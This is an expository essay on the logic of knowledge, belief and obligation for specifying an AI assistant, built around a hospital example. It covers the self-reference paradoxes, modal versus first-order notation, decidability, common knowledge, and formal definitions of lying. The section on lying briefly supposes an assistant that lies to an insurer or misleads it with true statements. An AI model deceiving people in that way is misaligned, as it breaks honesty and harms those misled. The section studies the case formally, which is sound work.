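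Line 6 is the most questionable step. The proof of δ relied on axiom T, so when we apply necessitation to δ, we assume that the assistant knows the relevant instance of T. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow, 2025) cites two philosophers who propose restricting necessitation. However, an earlier paradox by Kaplan and Montague (1960), which Gorbow also states, does not need the general rule. It uses a sentence κ equivalent to "the assistant knows that κ is false". If κ were true, the assistant would know ¬κ, and by T, κ would be false. So κ is false. This argument uses only arithmetic and one instance of T. If the assistant knows that instance, and knows whatever follows by arithmetic from what it knows, then it knows ¬κ, which makes κ true and contradicts the proof that κ is false.

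### Thomason's extension to belief

Beliefs can be false, so a designer might hope that belief escapes the paradox. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that dropping T is not enough. He considered an agent with these properties:

- It believes the theorems of logic and arithmetic.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens (axiom K).
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it (axiom 4).
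- For every sentence φ, it believes "if I believe φ, then φ".

Arithmetic proves that some sentence δ is equivalent to "the agent does not believe δ", so the agent believes this equivalence. It also believes that if it believes δ, then δ. By the reasoning of lines 1 to 5, it concludes that it does not believe δ, and then concludes δ. So it believes δ, and by axiom 4 it believes that it believes δ. It therefore believes a contradiction, and hence every sentence. If we add axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs, the theory itself becomes inconsistent.

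KD45, the usual modal logic for belief, has the fourth property, arrogant as it may sound. Axiom 5 makes accessibility Euclidean, and in a Euclidean relation every world accessible from somewhere is accessible from itself. The agent's beliefs are therefore true at every world compatible with them, so it believes that they are true. For example, the assistant whose message to the doctor bounced was wrong about the message and certain that it was not wrong about anything. KD45 is nevertheless consistent, because its language contains no sentence like δ.

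### Which sentences the axioms may apply to

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque replied in 1988 that a designer can keep belief and knowledge as predicates by restricting the sentences that replace φ in the axioms. Bolander calls the safe ones "regular". In a regular sentence, the belief predicate applies only to quotations of regular formulas, never directly to a variable. Regular sentences correspond to sentences of a first-order modal language, and des Rivières and Levesque proved consistency by translating from such a logic. Under this restriction, both Montague's principles for knowledge and Thomason's for belief are consistent with arithmetic.

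Many useful sentences are regular, including ∃x Know('telephone(Mike) = x') if quotations can contain free variables, as Bolander's can. This sentence means that there is a number the agent knows to be Mike's. But δ is not regular, because it applies Know to a name that diag has to compute. The rule that the assistant believes everything the doctor told it is not regular either, so the restriction removes much of what made predicates attractive. The designer can still write the rule but cannot substitute it for φ in the axioms. Therefore, if the doctor knows that the assistant believes everything she told it, we can no longer use axiom T to conclude that it does.

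Morreau and Kraus (1998), in *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes*, recovered part of the loss. In Bolander's version of their result, the axioms may also apply to sentences that quantify over a limited class of sentences, and he proves consistency when that class is the regular sentences. The rule then becomes "the assistant believes every regular sentence that the doctor told it". This restriction would make little difference in a hospital, because doctors send far more messages like "the potassium is high", which is regular, than like "the laboratory believes everything it reports", which is not.

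Bolander extended the safe class further and showed how close it comes to the limit of what is safe. The sentence "the assistant does not believe some message in today's inbox" is harmless on most days. But if it is the only message in the inbox, it is true exactly when the assistant does not believe it. If the assistant also believes it exactly when it is true, then it is true exactly when it is false. The danger can therefore depend on what else is in the inbox, so a designer cannot always recognise a dangerous sentence by its wording.

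Bolander's consistency proof uses a model in which the agent believes a safe sentence if and only if it is true. One such model is enough to prove the axioms consistent. A specification of the hospital assistant would also include false beliefs, such as the one about the bounced message, and the designer would have to recheck consistency after adding them.

Other authors keep the same range of sentences and change the principles. Perlis divides Montague's two principles between two predicates. His agent believes every theorem, and it knows a sentence if the sentence is true and the agent believes it. Belief then obeys necessitation and knowledge obeys T, but neither obeys both. His first theory of this kind is "static", because it defines belief as provability from a fixed set of axioms. When a new blood test adds to the assistant's beliefs, the definition is out of date. Perlis therefore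 also looked for a "dynamic" theory that remains correct when the agent gains new information.

Gorbow replaces the schema Know('φ') → φ with a single axiom, which states that every sentence an agent knows is true. His theory has a separate truth predicate and allows the step from "'φ' is true" to φ for ordinary sentences but not for all sentences, so Montague's argument fails at line 2. Gorbow also uses a self-referential sentence to define common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of something if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. He derives the properties of common knowledge from those of individual knowledge.

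### Are operators any safer?

Montague's theorem led many researchers to prefer operators. S5 contains both T and necessitation, and it is consistent. Perlis objects that this comparison is unfair, since the usual modal languages cannot refer to their own sentences. He therefore adds a truth predicate and a substitution function to S5. These additions let a designer state the rule about the doctor with an operator:

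∀x(Told(doctor, i, x) → B_i True(x))

Perlis's axioms for truth are consistent by themselves. But the enlarged language contains a sentence δ equivalent to ¬K True('δ'), and for this sentence the truth axioms, with necessitation and axiom K, let us replace K True('δ') with Kδ. Montague's argument then leads to a contradiction as before. So the operators had avoided the contradiction because they could express less. Other axioms for truth avoid it too, and Gorbow describes an approach, based on an idea of Kripke's, that combines an operator with a truth predicate without contradiction.

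Self-reference can also arise from what an agent knows about its own program. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) studies idealised machines that know arithmetic and know nothing false. Such a machine can know that everything it knows is true, or know which program generates its knowledge, but not both. William Reinhardt proved the impossibility in 1986, and Alexander simplified the proof and constructed a machine of each kind. Although Alexander writes knowledge as an operator, K, a machine that knows it is program number e can still reason about the sentence "program e never outputs this sentence", which plays the role of δ. No hospital assistant knows all of arithmetic, but a designer who specifies an ideal assistant with access to its own source code should not also specify that it knows it is infallible.

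*A new modal liar* (Parent, 2016) claims that operators lead to paradox even without these additions. It defines a proposition q as "q is not necessary", and takes □(q ↔ ¬□q) as true by definition. Suppose q is false. Then q is necessary, and so true by axiom T, which contradicts the supposition. So q is true, and therefore not necessary, which means it is false at some accessible world. The definition holds at that world too, so q is also necessary there and hence true there, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use necessitation.

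The argument is much weaker than Perlis's. The existence of δ is provable in arithmetic, whereas Parent has to assume that q exists. His derivation can equally be read as a proof that no proposition satisfies the definition of q, and in a Kripke model with reflexive accessibility none does. Parent is willing to agree that q is not a legitimate proposition, but objects that modal logic does not forbid the definition. Modal logic does not need to forbid it, because the definition can be refuted within the logic.

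### Quantifying over propositions

Modal logic can express general rules about belief without naming sentences. It needs variables that take the place of whole sentences, and quantifiers to bind them. If D p means that the doctor told the assistant that p, the rule about the doctor is:

∀p(D p → B_i p)

The rule about promises is ∀p(Promised_i p → O[i stit p]), where Promised_i p means that the assistant promised to see to it that p. In Kit Fine's semantics, p ranges over sets of worlds. Quantifying over these sets does not give the language names for its own formulas, so we cannot construct δ as Montague did. But propositional quantifiers also lead to surprising results.

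Suppose the laboratory and radiology between them know every truth about the patient, so that ∀p(p → K_a p ∨ K_b p). Then, surprisingly, one of the departments must know every such truth on its own. If the laboratory did not know that a rib is cracked and radiology did not know that the potassium is high, neither would know the true conjunction "a rib is cracked and the potassium is high", which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to any two truths. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, calls this Humberstone's paradox, after the logician Lloyd Humberstone.

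Humberstone's argument has variants for belief and for permission. If a hospital runs two assistants and specifies that whatever they both believe is true, then one of them has no false beliefs. Otherwise, each would have a false belief. Both would then believe that at least one of these two beliefs is true, and this shared belief would be false. Likewise, if every truth is permissible according to at least one of two moral codes, then one of the codes permits every truth.

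Fitch's paradox starts from the assumption that every truth is knowable, ∀p(p → ◇Kp), where ◇ means "it is possible that" and K means "somebody knows that". Suppose p is true and nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows that p" is also true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who did would know p, which would make the second half false. So if every truth is knowable, each truth is already known by somebody. If a designer specifies that the assistant can find out anything about the patient, including which facts the assistant doesn't know, the specification implies that the assistant already knows everything about the patient.

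Neither paradox makes the logic inconsistent, as Montague's does. They are arguments from modest assumptions to immodest conclusions, and both depend on applying "every proposition" to a conjunction. Fan blocks this step by allowing a model to contain two propositions without containing their conjunction. In his countermodel to Humberstone's argument there are three worlds, s, t and u, of which s is the actual one. The only propositions are p, true at s and t, and q, true at s and u. One agent's accessible world is t and the other's is u, so one knows p and the other knows q. Every truth in the domain has somebody who knows it, yet neither agent knows both. (Knowledge requires reflexive accessibility, but making s accessible from itself for both agents does not change the result.)

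Fan answers the charge that this restriction is ad hoc by arguing that principles about knowledge should cover only propositions a finite agent can grasp as candidates for knowledge. "p is true and nobody knows it" fails this test because knowing it would be self-defeating, and other conjunctions may fail because they are too much for one mind to hold.

That defence is more convincing for Fitch's sentence than for the hospital, since anyone can grasp that a patient has a cracked rib and a high potassium level. The restriction also weakens the rule about the doctor. If she tells the assistant both facts in one sentence, ∀p(D p → B_i p) yields a belief in the conjunction only if the designer has included that conjunction in the domain. It seems simpler to keep the full quantifier and assume only that the laboratory and radiology between them know every entry in the patient's record. The conjunction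 of two entries is not itself an entry, so Humberstone's argument cannot begin.

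## Translating modal logic into first-order logic: what is gained and lost

A belief predicate needs names for sentences, and those names make Montague's contradiction possible. First-order logic can also express belief without naming sentences, by quantifying over possible worlds. This works because a Kripke model is a set of worlds with relations between them, and first-order logic can describe any structure of that kind. Each accessibility relation becomes a two-place predicate of worlds, and each atomic sentence p becomes a one-place predicate, where p(x) means that p is true at world x.

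### The standard translation

Logicians call the rule that produces these first-order formulas the standard translation. It works from the outside of a formula inwards. If T_x(φ) is the translation of φ at world x, the clauses are:

| Modal formula | Translation at x |
|---|---|
| p | p(x) |
| ¬φ | ¬T_x(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | T_x(φ) ∧ T_x(ψ) |
| φ → ψ | T_x(φ) → T_x(ψ) |
| □φ | ∀y(R(x, y) → T_y(φ)) |
| ◇φ | ∃y(R(x, y) ∧ T_y(φ)) |

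In the last two rows, y must be a variable that does not yet occur in the translation.

Take O(B_i p → q), where p is "the patient's health has changed" and q is "the doctor has a message about the change". The formula means that it ought to be that the doctor has a message if the assistant believes there has been a change. Let R_O and R_B be the accessibility relations for obligation and belief. The translation takes one step for each symbol that combines or modifies sentences:

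1. O: ∀y(R_O(x, y) → T_y(B_i p → q))
2. The conditional: ∀y(R_O(x, y) → (T_y(B_i p) → q(y)))
3. B_i: ∀y(R_O(x, y) → (∀z(R_B(y, z) → p(z)) → q(y)))

Line 3 means that q is true at every ideal world y where the assistant believes p. The part with z defines believing p at y.

A modal formula and its first-order translation have the same truth value at every world of every model, because the translation's clauses only restate the truth conditions of the operators. Patrick Blackburn and Johan van Benthem write "There is practically nothing to prove" at the start of their proof in *Modal Logic: A Semantic Perspective*.

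Two of Wiegel's three objections to first-order logic fail against this version, leaving only the one about readability. The syntactical objection fails because R_B relates worlds and never takes a sentence as an argument. The objection about truth-functionality and opacity also fails. All the connectives in line 3 are truth-functional, but whether the assistant believes p at y depends on p at other worlds. Names that can change their reference get a world as an extra argument, so tel(mike, x) = tel(mary, x) does not imply tel(mike, y) = tel(mary, y).

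### Which version is easier to read?

Not counting brackets and commas, O(B_i p → q) has five symbols and its translation has seventeen. A designer can misplace a bracket in either notation, but only the translation has world variables to mix up. Suppose the designer writes q(x) instead of q(y) at the end of line 3. The formula is still grammatical, but it means that if the assistant is permitted to believe that the patient's health has changed, the doctor in fact has a message.

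So Wiegel is right about rules like the hospital's, but the advantage is limited. Each operator adds a fixed number of symbols to the translation, so a long formula is no worse in proportion than a short one. The designer can also define Bel(p, y) as an abbreviation for ∀z(R_B(y, z) → p(z)), which makes most of the difference disappear. (It does so by bringing back the modal operator in all but name.)

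First-order notation can be much shorter than modal notation if the modal language lacks the right operator. In *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, van Ditmarsch, Halpern, van der Hoek and colleagues (2015) discuss an operator E for "everyone in the group knows that". For a group of two agents, a and b, the formula ¬EE...E¬p with n copies of E has length 2n + 3 by their count. Without E, the shortest equivalent modal formula has a length of at least 2ⁿ, because each level must repeat everything below it for both agents. With ten levels, that is 23 symbols against at least 1,024. In first-order logic, the repetition is unnecessary because "R_a(x, y) or R_b(x, y)" covers both agents and appears only once at each level.

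### Theories that talk about worlds

Some researchers skip the modal formula and write axioms about worlds directly. In 1978 McCarthy solved two puzzles about knowledge with a predicate A(w1, w2, person, time). McCarthy explained in 1997 that it means that in world w1 it is possible, for that person at that time, that the world is w2, so A is an accessibility relation for knowledge. When somebody learns p, the worlds that were possible for them before remain possible only if p is true there.

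One of the puzzles concerns a king who puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. Each man can see the others' spots but not his own. The king tells them that at least one spot is white, though in fact all three are, and repeatedly asks them whether they know their own colour. His announcement leaves seven possible combinations. If only one spot were white, its owner would see two black spots and answer yes, so when everyone answers no, those three combinations are ruled out. If exactly two spots were white, their owners could now work out their colours, so a second round of noes rules out three more. Only the all-white combination remains, and everyone answers yes from the third question on.

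Because the person is an argument of A, first-order logic can quantify over people. "Every doctor on the ward knows p" can be written as a single formula with a variable for the person. In a modal language with a separate operator K_i for each agent, the formula has to list every doctor and must be rewritten when a new doctor joins the ward.

Robert Moore's theory of knowledge and action (1985) combines accessibility between worlds with the situation calculus, McCarthy's first-order language for actions. A situation is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Moore treated situations as possible worlds so he could express what an agent must know to act. For instance, an agent can open a safe by dialling its combination only if it knows the combination.

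Any such theory faces the frame problem, which is how to state compactly what an action leaves unchanged. Sending a message to the doctor does not alter the patient's blood group, for example, but stating such facts one by one would require an axiom for every pair of action and fact. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution uses one axiom for each changeable property, called a successor state axiom, under which the property holds after an action if and only if the action made it hold, or it held before and the action did not end it. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque (1993) wrote an axiom of this kind for the accessibility relation for knowledge. After the assistant reads a blood test, situations in which the result differs from the actual one are no longer accessible, so the assistant knows whether the potassium is high.

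Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, do the same for obligation. They want to specify legal contracts and contracts that run as programs, but their worked example is a door. An agent that unlocks it acquires an obligation to get it locked again, and locking it creates an obligation to notify a manager. Their O is an ordinary predicate, and O(s', s) means that s' is deontically accessible from s. They define obligation by the clause for the box:

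Oblg(φ, s) is short for ∀s'(O(s', s) → φ[s'])

Here φ[s'] means that φ is true in s'. Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig had ranked situations by how ideal they are in an earlier theory of 2004. Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking and specify how each type of action changes accessibility:

- Walking to the door creates no obligation and ends none. The situations accessible afterwards are the results of walking to the door in the situations accessible before.
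- Unlocking the door creates an obligation. The situations accessible afterwards result from some action in a previously accessible situation, and the door is locked in all of them.
- Notifying the manager ends an obligation. The situations accessible afterwards are those results of notifying in which the manager has not received the notice, so that notice is no longer obligatory.

The paper's correctness theorem states that an obligation-producing action creates its obligation, which lasts until it is met. The paper also extends regression, Reiter's method of removing actions from a question one at a time. A question about what is obligatory after ten actions becomes a longer question about the initial situation.

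The rule for ending obligations seems faulty. Notifying the manager has the same effect in the accessible situations as in the actual one, so no resulting situation is one where the manager lacks the notice. This leaves no situation accessible, and by the definition of Oblg everything is then obligatory, which axiom D is meant to prevent. The proof that the obligation ends assumes that some situation is still accessible.

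Even with a better rule, the theorem would suit only some duties. It would suit the assistant's duty to inform the doctor, which should end once she has the message. But the duty to keep a record private should continue, and on this account it would lapse after the next action that left the record private. Kalala and colleagues also leave violations, and the duties that arise from them, to future work. The paper does show how a designer can write obligations into an existing first-order theory of action, though the method is not specific to first-order notation. Van Benthem (2011), in *McCarthy variations in a modal key*, reanalyses regression with the axioms of dynamic epistemic logic, a modal logic of how events change what agents know.

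### Bisimulation

Every modal formula has a first-order translation, but some first-order formulas about worlds have no modal equivalent. Van Benthem found out exactly which, with a relation he first called a p-relation, according to *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (2025). It is now called a bisimulation. A bisimulation pairs worlds of one model with worlds of another so that, whenever w is paired with w':

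- w and w' make the same atomic sentences true.
- If v is accessible from w, some v' paired with v is accessible from w'.
- If v' is accessible from w', some v paired with v' is accessible from w.

For example, let the first model have a single world w, which is accessible from itself. The second model has two worlds, u and v, and only v is accessible from each of them. The sentence p is true at all three worlds. We can pair w with both u and v. Paired worlds agree on the atomic sentences, and the step from w to itself matches the steps from u to v and from v to itself, since each step leads to a world where p is true and from which another such step is possible.

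Paired worlds make the same modal formulas true. Suppose w is paired with w', and ◇φ is true at w because φ is true at some accessible world v. The second condition guarantees a world v' that is accessible from w' and paired with v. If φ has the same truth value at paired worlds, then φ is true at v', so ◇φ is true at w'. The same reasoning with the third condition shows that if ◇φ is true at w', it is true at w. The argument can be repeated for formulas of any length.

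If the arrows in the example are belief arrows, the assistant has ruled out the world it is in at u but not at w. The first-order formula R_B(x, x) is therefore true at w and false at u, but no modal formula distinguishes the two worlds. Axiom T corresponds to reflexivity only when it must hold under every assignment of truth values to atomic sentences, and here the assignment is fixed. The formula ∀p(B_i p → p), which quantifies over propositions, does distinguish the worlds. It is true at w but false at u, because at u the assistant believes the proposition that is true only at v.

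Van Benthem proved that a first-order formula φ(x) is equivalent to the translation of a modal formula if and only if it has the same truth value at any two worlds that a bisimulation pairs. A designer can therefore test whether a requirement goes beyond basic modal logic by looking for two paired worlds where its truth values differ. The requirement that the assistant never rule out the actual world does go beyond basic modal logic, but the loss is small here because the assistant at u has no false belief that a modal formula could express.

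### The cost of deciding validity

In return for using this weaker language, a designer gets an algorithm that decides whether a specification implies a given property, for example that the insurer never receives the diagnosis. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic as a whole. A first-order theorem prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

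The basic modal logics are decidable. If a formula of length n is true at some world of some model, it is true in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain, so a program could in principle try all the small models. To decide whether φ is valid, the program checks whether ¬φ is satisfiable, which means true somewhere. Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, established how the cost depends on the axioms and operators, and the usual picture is this:

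| Logic | Deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|
| S5 and KD45 with one agent | NP-complete, like ordinary propositional logic |
| K, T and S4; S5 and KD45 with two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| The many-agent logics with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | Undecidable |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, in PSPACE if a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it, however long the computation takes, and in EXPTIME if exponential time is enough. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Nearly everyone expects all three rows of decidable logics to need more than polynomial time in the worst case, but researchers have proved this only for EXPTIME.

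Checking a modal formula against one given model takes much less computation. A program can label each world with the truth values of the shortest parts of the formula and then work up to the whole, in polynomial time. The same task in first-order logic requires polynomial space, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. However, the models can be enormous. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can produce 2²⁰ worlds, which is more than a million.

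Translated formulas are as easy to decide as the originals, so decidability is no reason to prefer modal notation. The translations make up a small, well-behaved part of first-order logic. Each needs only two variables if it reuses them, and first-order logic with two variables is decidable. (Transitivity needs a third variable, so S4 requires a different argument.) McCarthy argues similarly in *Modality for Robots II* (2000) that less expressive systems correspond to subsets of the sentences and inferences of a stronger one. He wanted reasoners that people could restrict to such subsets, but complained that the theorem provers of the time were not controllable enough. Modal syntax automatically enforces the restriction that a designer using first-order logic has to maintain by discipline.

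### Linking axioms and quantifiers

Putting two decidable modal logics side by side, with no axioms that connect their operators, gives another decidable logic. Connecting axioms can destroy this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two operators [1] and [2], each obeying only the axioms of K, together with an operator for "at every world" and this linking axiom:

[1][2]φ → [2][1]φ

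The combination is undecidable. The axiom requires that any point reachable by a 2-arrow followed by a 1-arrow is also reachable by a 1-arrow followed by a 2-arrow, so the arrows can form the squares of an infinite grid. Formulas can then describe a tiling of the grid in which adjoining edges must match, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether it can cover the grid this way.

An innocent requirement on an agent's memory has the same shape. If the assistant knows that φ will be true after it sends a message, then after sending it the assistant should know that φ is true:

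K_i[send]φ → [send]K_i φ

This formula alone does not make a logic undecidable, but many of the combinations that risk undecidability involve knowledge and time. A link such as "whatever the assistant knows, it believes" is safer in this respect because it requires only that every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow, which creates no squares.

Searching for a plan can also be undecidable even when checking a formula is decidable. A hospital might want the assistant to find a series of actions after which the doctor knows the diagnosis and the insurer does not. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists this kind of planning as undecidable if the actions can change facts and their preconditions can mention what agents know.

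Adding quantifiers over people and records makes a modal logic undecidable, because it then includes first-order logic, which is itself undecidable. This weakens the complexity argument for modal logic, since Halpern's own solution to the telephone example quantifies over numbers. A hospital with a fixed list of people and records can avoid quantifiers by writing out every case, but with 3 insurers and 1,000 records, the rule "no insurer has any private record" becomes up to 3,000 conditions.

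### Common knowledge

A surgeon and an anaesthetist may both know about a patient's allergy while each doubts whether the other knows. Before an operation they should have common knowledge of it, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, a group has common knowledge of p at a world x if p is true at every world reachable from x by a finite chain of arrows, where each arrow may belong to any member of the group.

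No first-order formula about worlds and accessibility can express this. The proof uses compactness, the property of first-order logic that a set of formulas can be true together if each finite part of it can:

1. Suppose that a formula χ(x) is true exactly where the group has common knowledge of p.
2. For each number n, let σ_n(x) be the formula "p is true at every world n arrows from x". Consider the infinite set that consists of ¬χ(x) and all the σ_n(x).
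3. Any finite part of this set can be true. Take a chain of worlds longer than the largest n in that part, with p false only at the far end. The group does not have common knowledge of p, but the failure is too far away for those formulas to detect.
4. By compactness, the whole set can be true at some world. There, p is true at every world that any finite chain reaches, so the group has common knowledge of p. But ¬χ(x) is also true there, which contradicts line 1.

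Basic modal logic cannot define common knowledge either, but modal logicians can add an operator C_G for it and still have a decidable logic, though one with the higher complexity shown in the table. McCarthy's 1978 theory instead treats a group as an extra "pseudo-person" who knows what the group knows jointly. First-order axioms can guarantee that whatever the pseudo-person knows is common knowledge, but not the converse, because they cannot rule out that the pseudo-person considers possible a world that no finite chain reaches. The natural remedy is to add set theory, which can describe chains of any finite length. Halpern agreed that set theory can express common knowledge, but objected that it is "highly undecidable".

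### McCarthy, Wansing and Halpern

That objection comes from a debate that began with McCarthy's 1997 article. One of his challenges to modal logic was the sentence "I want him to believe that I know he has lied", which contains three modalities. The sentence is easy to write down if each modality has its own operator. Finding the right axioms to link them is difficult, and the same difficulty arises in first-order logic.

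McCarthy also wanted new modalities to need "no more fuss than introducing a new predicate". People often invent them, for example when they create the institution of owing money, and he thought a program with human-level intelligence should be able to do the same. Wansing (1998), in *Modality, Of Course! Modal Logic, Si!*, answers that new predicates need axioms as much as new operators do, and may require further objects such as actions and events. He adds that people usually translate one logic into another to explain the original or to transfer results to it, and that nobody takes the translation as a reason to give up the original.

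Wansing's reply seems right for a designer who adds one operator and thinks about its axioms, but it does not fully meet McCarthy's demand that programs handle modalities as objects. In a first-order theory of worlds, one could write R(m, x, y), with a variable m for the modality, and quantify over modalities as McCarthy quantified over persons, which the basic modal language has no way to do.

McCarthy's hardest challenge is to prove that somebody does not know something. In his second puzzle, Mr. S knows the sum of two numbers between 2 and 99, and Mr. P knows their product. They work out the numbers by hearing each other admit to not knowing them. If the product is 52, the numbers could be 4 and 13 or 2 and 26. But "Mr. P knows that the product is 52" does not imply that he doesn't know the numbers, since somebody might have told him. The theory has to include the assumptions that both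 men know only what they have heard, and that they know this about each other. In McCarthy's theory, one can require that there is an accessible world for every pair of numbers with the right product. In 2000 he was still offering the puzzle as a challenge to Halpern. Halpern had answered the earlier ones with first-order modal logic, and McCarthy replied that this logic is highly undecidable.

The hospital has the same problem, because its privacy rule is about what the insurer does not know. A log showing that the assistant never sent the diagnosis does not prove that the insurer doesn't know it, since the insurer may have inferred it from an invoice for insulin. A designer who starts from a particular Kripke model can build in the insurer's ignorance by including enough accessible worlds, but one who starts from axioms has to state the limits of the insurer's information explicitly, in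 either notation.

By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed mostly about who should use the logic. Halpern meant it for people who design robots. McCarthy replied that if logic is useful to designers, then robots with human-level intelligence must be able to use it too, and he feared that Halpern had given up on building such robots. Halpern's position is enough for the narrower job of specifying a hospital assistant, where a restricted language that a program can check is worth some loss of expressive power. But Halpern had his own reservations about modal logic and doubted that possible worlds suit intention. Translation doesn't resolve that doubt, because the first-order version quantifies over the same worlds.

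## Belief and knowledge: what the operators assume of a machine

Modal notation and its first-order translation use the same truth clause for belief. A designer who adopts this clause assumes certain things about the agent, and assumes more with each added axiom. Some of these assumptions are easy for a program to meet, but one is impossible for any program or person.

### Consistency and introspection

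The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls the choice of principles for knowledge and belief a central problem in the field. The case of the hospital assistant gives some reasons to hesitate over the usual choices, KD45 for belief and S5 for knowledge.

Axiom D requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent. Suppose two laboratories report potassium levels of 6.1 and 4.2 for the same blood sample. A database can store both numbers, but an assistant that satisfies D cannot believe both. The designer has to decide what it believes instead, perhaps only that one laboratory reported 6.1 and the other 4.2. Dropping D does not avoid this decision, because if K and necessitation remain, an assistant with contradictory beliefs believes every sentence, including those unrelated to the blood sample.

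Axiom 4 is also called positive introspection. Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, objects to it that somebody can believe that it is raining without having any second belief about the first. A program can easily be in this position. One module of the assistant concludes that the potassium is high, and the module that answers questions about the assistant itself has not yet read the conclusion. Páez replaces axiom 4 with a weaker one:

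B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬B_i φ

The second module may now lag behind the first, but it must not conclude that the assistant has no such belief. This restriction is enough to explain what is wrong with "the potassium is high, but I do not believe it", a kind of sentence that G. E. Moore made famous. The sentence can be true of an agent, but an agent that believed it would believe both that the potassium is high and that it did not believe this, which Páez's axiom rules out.

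Axiom 5, negative introspection, requires an agent to recognise when it lacks a belief. This seems useful in a hospital, where an assistant with no belief about a patient's penicillin allergy should recognise that it has none. If the assistant's beliefs are the entries in a fixed form, it can check the form. But if they include everything that follows from a set of first-order rules, it must recognise every sentence that does not follow, and Church and Turing's result means that no program can do this for all sets of rules.

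Applied to knowledge, axiom 5 also causes trouble for any agent that can be wrong. Take the bounced message again, and let p be "the doctor has the result":

1. The assistant believes p, but p is false.
2. The assistant does not know p (by T).
3. It knows that it does not know p (by 5 for knowledge).
4. It believes that it does not know p (if agents believe whatever they know).

So whenever an agent falsely believes p, it also believes that it does not know p. A cautious agent might do this, but many agents that are sure of p also believe that they know p. Such an agent would have contradictory beliefs at line 4, which D forbids, so it could never falsely believe p. A designer who wants an assistant that can be confidently wrong should give up axiom 5 for knowledge.

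### Defining a lie

Let Say_ij φ mean that i tells j that φ. The simplest definition of lying requires only a statement and a belief:

Say_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, tests such formulas against conditions from the philosophical literature. They amount to the usual definition of lying, with the proviso that a lie need not succeed. Heidenreich finds that a formula by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues from 2010 meets all of them:

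Say_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ

The second formula adds the condition that i intends j to believe φ. Suppose that during a test of the hospital's alarms, the assistant sends the ward a message about a cardiac arrest, and everybody knows it is a drill. The message is a lie under the first formula but not under the second, because the assistant does not intend anyone to believe it.

Both formulas use belief, whereas Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Under that definition, axiom T implies that only false statements can be lies, so passing on a correct laboratory value to mislead someone would never count as lying. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) gives another reason to prefer belief operators: lies produce false beliefs in the hearer, which knowledge operators cannot represent.

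The intention condition is more controversial. Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition implies that the liar intends the hearer to believe that the liar believes φ (I_i B_j B_i φ). Heidenreich rejects this because the liar should intend the hearer to believe φ itself. But suppose the insurer already has the true potassium level, and the assistant says the level is normal so that the insurer will think the hospital has missed the problem. The assistant does not expect to change the insurer's mind about the potassium, yet many people would call its statement a lie. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) formalises twelve definitions from the philosophical literature, so a designer should not expect one formula to fit every use of the word "lie".

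A speaker can also assert φ while having no belief either way. Philosophers call a related kind of indifference to truth bullshit, after Harry Frankfurt, and *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* calls such a statement a bluffing announcement. A single rule excludes it together with lying:

Say_ij φ → B_i φ

By axiom D, an agent that believes ¬φ does not believe φ, so the rule forbids lies without mentioning intention. It would also forbid the drill, so the designer would need to add an exception. And it permits deception by true statements. The assistant could correctly tell the insurer that the patient came in for a routine appointment, intending the insurer to conclude that the patient is in good health. The designer needs the intention operator again to describe this deception, because it depends on that intention.

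Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, combine belief, intention and communication in one logic and prove that nobody can sincerely assert Moore's sentence. Their communication operator obeys K, D and necessitation, so everybody is always communicating every theorem, and nobody can communicate a contradiction. If the designer treats arithmetic as true at every world, the logic cannot represent an honest arithmetic mistake. Suppose the assistant miscalculates the total of seven 497 mg doses and reports 3,579 mg instead of 3,479 mg. The equation "7 × 497 = 3,579" is false at every world, so in this logic the assistant can neither believe it nor say it. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge the general problem as a fundamental difficulty of Kripke semantics and leave it aside.

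### Logical omniscience

The general problem is logical omniscience: an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose ψ follows from φ₁ and φ₂. Then:

1. φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ) (provable, since ψ follows from the other two)
2. B_i(φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ)) (by necessitation)
3. B_i φ₁ → B_i(φ₂ → ψ) (from 2, by axiom K)
4. B_i φ₁ → (B_i φ₂ → B_i ψ) (from 3, by axiom K)

The same steps work for any finite number of premises. With no premises, necessitation alone implies that the agent believes every theorem. The derivation does not use axioms D, T, 4 or 5, so choosing a different combination of them does not avoid the result. In terms of worlds, the laws of logic hold at every accessible world, so whatever follows from sentences true at all these worlds is also true at all of them.

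Suppose the assistant sends the insurer a monthly table of drug use by ward and age group. The table names nobody, but someone who solved several hundred simultaneous equations could work out from it that a particular patient has HIV. The assistant believes every entry in the table, and it is a mathematical truth that these entries imply the diagnosis. So the logic implies that the assistant believed, when it sent the table, that it was giving away the diagnosis.

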